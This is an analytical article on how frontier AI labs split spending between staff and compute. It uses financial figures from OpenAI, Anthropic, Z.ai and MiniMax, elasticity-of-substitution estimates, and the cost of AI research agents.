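Staff account for 23% of Z.ai's spending and 15% of MiniMax's. The gap is partly due to inference and other costs, which make up 39% of MiniMax's total but only 18% of Z.ai's. MiniMax runs consumer apps, which need computing power for their users and usually a marketing budget. As a share of staff and research compute alone, staff spending is 28% at Z.ai and 25% at MiniMax, though these figures include all staff, not just researchers.

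Epoch AI took the staff figures, which include stock pay, from the accountants' reports attached to the listing documents. The compute figures come from the main text of those documents, so they are somewhat less reliable. "Other" is the remainder of the total, so it would include any compute or staff costs that Epoch AI missed.

Both periods ended before the companies went public, when MiniMax had revenue of only $53 million and Z.ai only $27 million. Inference was just 3% of Z.ai's operating cost. If Z.ai gains customers, inference will become a larger share of the total and the staff share will fall, even if the company keeps the same balance between researchers and research compute.

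## Is the staff share falling, and what can forecasters infer from it?

The staff share is falling at OpenAI. At Anthropic it rose for a year, then dropped sharply in the third quarter of 2026. These trends help forecasters project what labs will spend, but they are weak evidence about whether compute can replace researchers, because chip supply and customer demand also affect the share.

### Why pay per person can soar while the share falls

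Staff cost is the number of employees multiplied by the average cost of each. The staff share falls whenever compute spending grows faster than staff cost, however much each employee earns.

Pay for top researchers rose steeply in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. In August, The Verge reported that OpenAI had promised special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. OpenAI also cut new employees' wait for their first shares to vest from a year to six months. It dropped the wait in December, according to The Wall Street Journal.

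These sums are small next to a frontier lab's other costs. If the special bonuses averaged $1 million and OpenAI spread them over two years, they would cost $0.5 billion a year, about 1.5% of its 2025 spending. Ten packages of $100 million, each spread over four years, would add $0.25 billion a year. The vesting change probably costs less, since it doesn't make any grant larger. It mainly lets people who leave in their first months keep shares they would have lost.

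Compute spending has grown much faster. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that it was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, less than it spent every five days in the third quarter of 2026.

### The growth arithmetic

Staff accounted for about 26% of Anthropic's combined spending on staff and compute in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's share in 2025 was also about 26%, counting only stock pay as staff cost and only Microsoft's charges as compute. At 26%, a lab spends 35 cents on staff for every dollar of compute. If compute spending then grows to 4 times its level in a year and staff cost to 2.5 times, the lab spends 22 cents on staff per dollar of compute, and the staff share falls to 18%. After a second year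 at the same growth rates, it falls to 12%.

The 2.5 is an assumption, but growth can be measured from Anthropic's figures. Its staff costs grew about 3.8 times a year, from a quarterly average of $0.27 billion in the first half of 2025 to $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Headcount grew about 2.7 times a year over a similar period, so the average cost per employee rose roughly 40% a year. The assumed 2.5 would be about right if pay per employee stopped rising. Compute spending grew about 4.7 times a year over the same months, somewhat faster than You's longer-run rate.

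The table applies different growth rates to the same starting share of 26%.

| Growth rates used | Compute, per year | Staff, per year | Share after one year | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed staff growth | 4× | 2.5× | 18% | 12% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 4.7× | 3.8× | 22% | 19% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 3.8× | 5.9× | 35% | 45% |
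| OpenAI, stock pay only | 3× | 1.5× | 15% | 8% |

The two Anthropic rows start in the same months, but the staff share rises over the shorter window and falls over the one that runs a quarter longer. The longer window is the better guide, though it ends in an unusual quarter. The direction is clearer for OpenAI, because its stock pay grew by about a third in 2025 and, judging from early 2026, by about half in 2026, far short of tripling.

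### OpenAI's projections to 2030

OpenAI reportedly projects that its stock pay will rise by about $3 billion a year, from $6 billion in 2025 to $9 billion in 2026 and $21 billion in 2030. The total for 2026 through 2030 would be $75 billion. Projected compute spending over the same five years is $665 billion, according to press reports, so stock pay would be about 10% of stock pay and compute combined. No projection of cash pay is available. If stock is 63% to 80% of staff cost, the range used earlier for 2025, total staff cost would be $94 billion to $119 billion, or 12% to 15% of staff and compute spending combined.

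A five-year average doesn't show how spending changes from year to year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That leaves $615 billion for the following four years, which is consistent with spending growing about 50% a year.

| OpenAI | Compute ($bn) | Stock pay ($bn) | Stock pay as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
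| 2026 | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| 2027 | 75 | 12 | 14% |
| 2028 | 113 | 15 | 12% |
| 2029 | 170 | 18 | 10% |
| 2030 | 256 | 21 | 8% |

The decline after 2026 comes entirely from the assumption that stock pay rises by the same dollar amount each year. An extra $3 billion is a 50% increase in 2026 but a 17% increase in 2030. If stock pay kept growing by 50% a year, as compute does in the table, its share would stay at 15%.

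The stock pay projection has been accurate so far. The $2.3 billion reported for the first quarter of 2026 equals an annual rate of $9.2 billion, almost exactly as projected. OpenAI's forecasts of its overall spending needs have been much less stable. In September 2025 The Information reported that the company expected to burn $115 billion in cash through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously forecast. A similar revision to the compute figure would affect the share more than any likely error in stock pay. With $1 trillion of compute and the same stock pay, the five-year share would be 7%.

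### What a falling share implies about substitution

Some forecasters also want the staff share to help judge whether research would speed up dramatically if AI systems could do the work of AI researchers. Labs would then have much more research labor but, at first, the same number of chips, so the speedup would depend on how well labor can make up for scarce compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *s*. When the wage rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs increases its compute per worker by *s* percent. Labor and compute are substitutes if *s* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

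Suppose *s* is constant, the wage is *w* and a unit of compute costs *r*. The cheapest way to do a given amount of research then satisfies:

compute ÷ workers = *c* × (*w* ÷ *r*)^*s*

Here *c* is a constant that depends on how useful each input is. Multiplying both sides by *r* ÷ *w* turns quantities into spending:

compute spending ÷ staff spending = *c* × (*w* ÷ *r*)^(*s* − 1)

Take a lab that spends 25% of its research budget on staff, and let the wage quadruple relative to the price of compute.

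| *s* | Change in compute spending per dollar of staff spending | New staff share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | halves | 40% |
| 1 | none | 25% |
| 1.5 | doubles | 14% |
| 2 | quadruples | 8% |

So if the staff share falls while compute gets cheaper relative to labor, *s* is probably above 1. OpenAI's figures give a rough example. It spent about $1.14 on research compute per dollar of stock pay in 2024, and about $1.77 in 2025 if Microsoft's research charges are used as a proxy for research compute. If the wage doubled relative to the price of compute between the two years, *s* would be about 1.6, and if it quadrupled, about 1.3.

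This inference is doubtful because the formula assumes that a lab can buy as much compute as it wants at the going price. When chips are scarce, a lab may have to buy less, which leaves its staff share higher than it would choose. As supply improves, the lab buys more compute and the share falls, even if prices and *s* stay the same. Supply looks tight. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Industry investment is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that much faster growth in production would require dramatic economic changes.

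Lack of capital could have the same effect, but the evidence for it is weaker. In a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the company's data-center plans, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Financing could become an obstacle later, since Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 finding that five large technology companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow that year.

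Inference compute is a more basic problem. It is not an input to research, so a lab with a popular product will see its staff share fall whatever the value of *s*. The formula can therefore mislead when applied to a whole company, as it does for Anthropic's third quarter. Short-term compute had become more expensive, yet compute's share of spending rose. Taken literally, the formula then suggests that staff and compute are complements, the opposite of the conclusion from OpenAI's figures. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic earned more revenue in that quarter than in the previous six months and needed the compute to serve its customers.

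Stock pay also makes the wage hard to measure, because its recorded cost depends on past valuations rather than on what a new researcher costs today. Two labs that compete for the same people can therefore record very different wages.

### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, avoided part of the inference problem by estimating *s* from research compute alone. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, and are drawn from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a financial data company, and compute prices from chip rental rates. Wages come from DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early nonprofit filings where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites.

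The baseline version treats research as a combination of labor and raw compute and gives an *s* of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and gives an *s* of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

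The answers differ because the price of compute and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions. If wages double, a unit of compute halves in price and the largest training run becomes 100 times bigger, then relative to wages, compute costs a quarter as much and a full-scale experiment costs 25 times as much. Labs meanwhile spend a larger share of their money on compute. In the baseline version, they have shifted toward the input that got cheaper, as they would if staff and compute were substitutes. In the other version, they have spent more on the input that got more expensive, as they would if the two were complements.

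Whitfill and Wu reran both versions with other samples and methods.

| Sample or method | *s* with raw compute | *s* with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

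The evidence that staff and compute are substitutes is weaker than the main estimate suggests. A different way of calculating compute prices puts *s* slightly below 1, and the estimate for 2020 onward is too imprecise to rule out 1.

A deeper flaw in the case for complements is that it relies on an assumed figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data, so they assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it holds the number of large experiments constant. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, once as a control and once inside the research compute figure, which pushes the estimate toward zero regardless of what the labs did.

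The ratio looks far too low. Epoch AI's later comparison implies that OpenAI's other research compute in 2024 cost more than nine times as much as its final training runs. A constant error would not affect either estimate of *s*, but if the ratio rose over the decade, the baseline estimate is too low.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, the pace of improvement in AI algorithms depends on research effort and on how much past progress helps or hinders new discoveries. If labor and compute are substitutes, AI systems doing research could set off explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, explosive growth requires each advance to make the next proportional advance easier. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

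A common middle assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is exactly 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses such a model, with software progress proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. METR, an independent AI evaluator, had estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the figure falls below 50% after accounting for the extra research compute a lab would buy to supply its more productive researchers.

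In this model, labs that can freely choose how much labor and compute to use spend 55% of their research budget on labor, whatever the prices. At the two listed Chinese labs, staff pay was only 25% to 28% of combined spending on staff and research compute. Either the model's exponents don't fit those companies, or the companies couldn't choose freely, or they used some of what they recorded as compute in place of labor.

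### AI agents count as compute

The last possibility is becoming important at the largest labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 240 working days, that is $576,000. OpenAI's accounts would count the cost of this use as compute, though the agents write code and monitor experiments, work that researchers used to do themselves.

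The list price exceeds what the agents cost OpenAI to run. If the cost were, say, 40% of the list price, the yearly figure would be about $230,000. But the median understates average use, because a minority of researchers use far more than the rest. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the median for mid-August was just over $600 a day, but the top tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 a day, so the average must have been at least $940 a day.

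Coding-agent use is growing too fast for either figure to stay current. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimated the recent pace from the value of researchers' use at list prices. That pace can't last, since a year of monthly doubling would take median use to almost $10 million a day. But even a few more months of it would make the cost of agents comparable to researchers' pay.

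The staff share can then fall while the share spent on research labor, human and AI, rises. If a lab spends $1 billion on research staff and $3 billion on research compute, including $0.4 billion to run agents, staff are 25% of the total, and staff and agents together are 35%. Doubling spending on agents, with nothing else changed, lowers the staff share to 23% but raises the combined share to 41%.

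Forecasters need to separate compute that runs agents from compute that runs experiments, because agents may replace human work even if neither humans nor agents can replace experiments. The economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the replacement of human work, and leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments slows progress.

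So far, agents have not removed the need for staff. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of researchers' effort, and compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. Company accounts don't separate these uses of compute, but labs could publish the split. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how a lab allocates its compute and how much of its research is done by AI.
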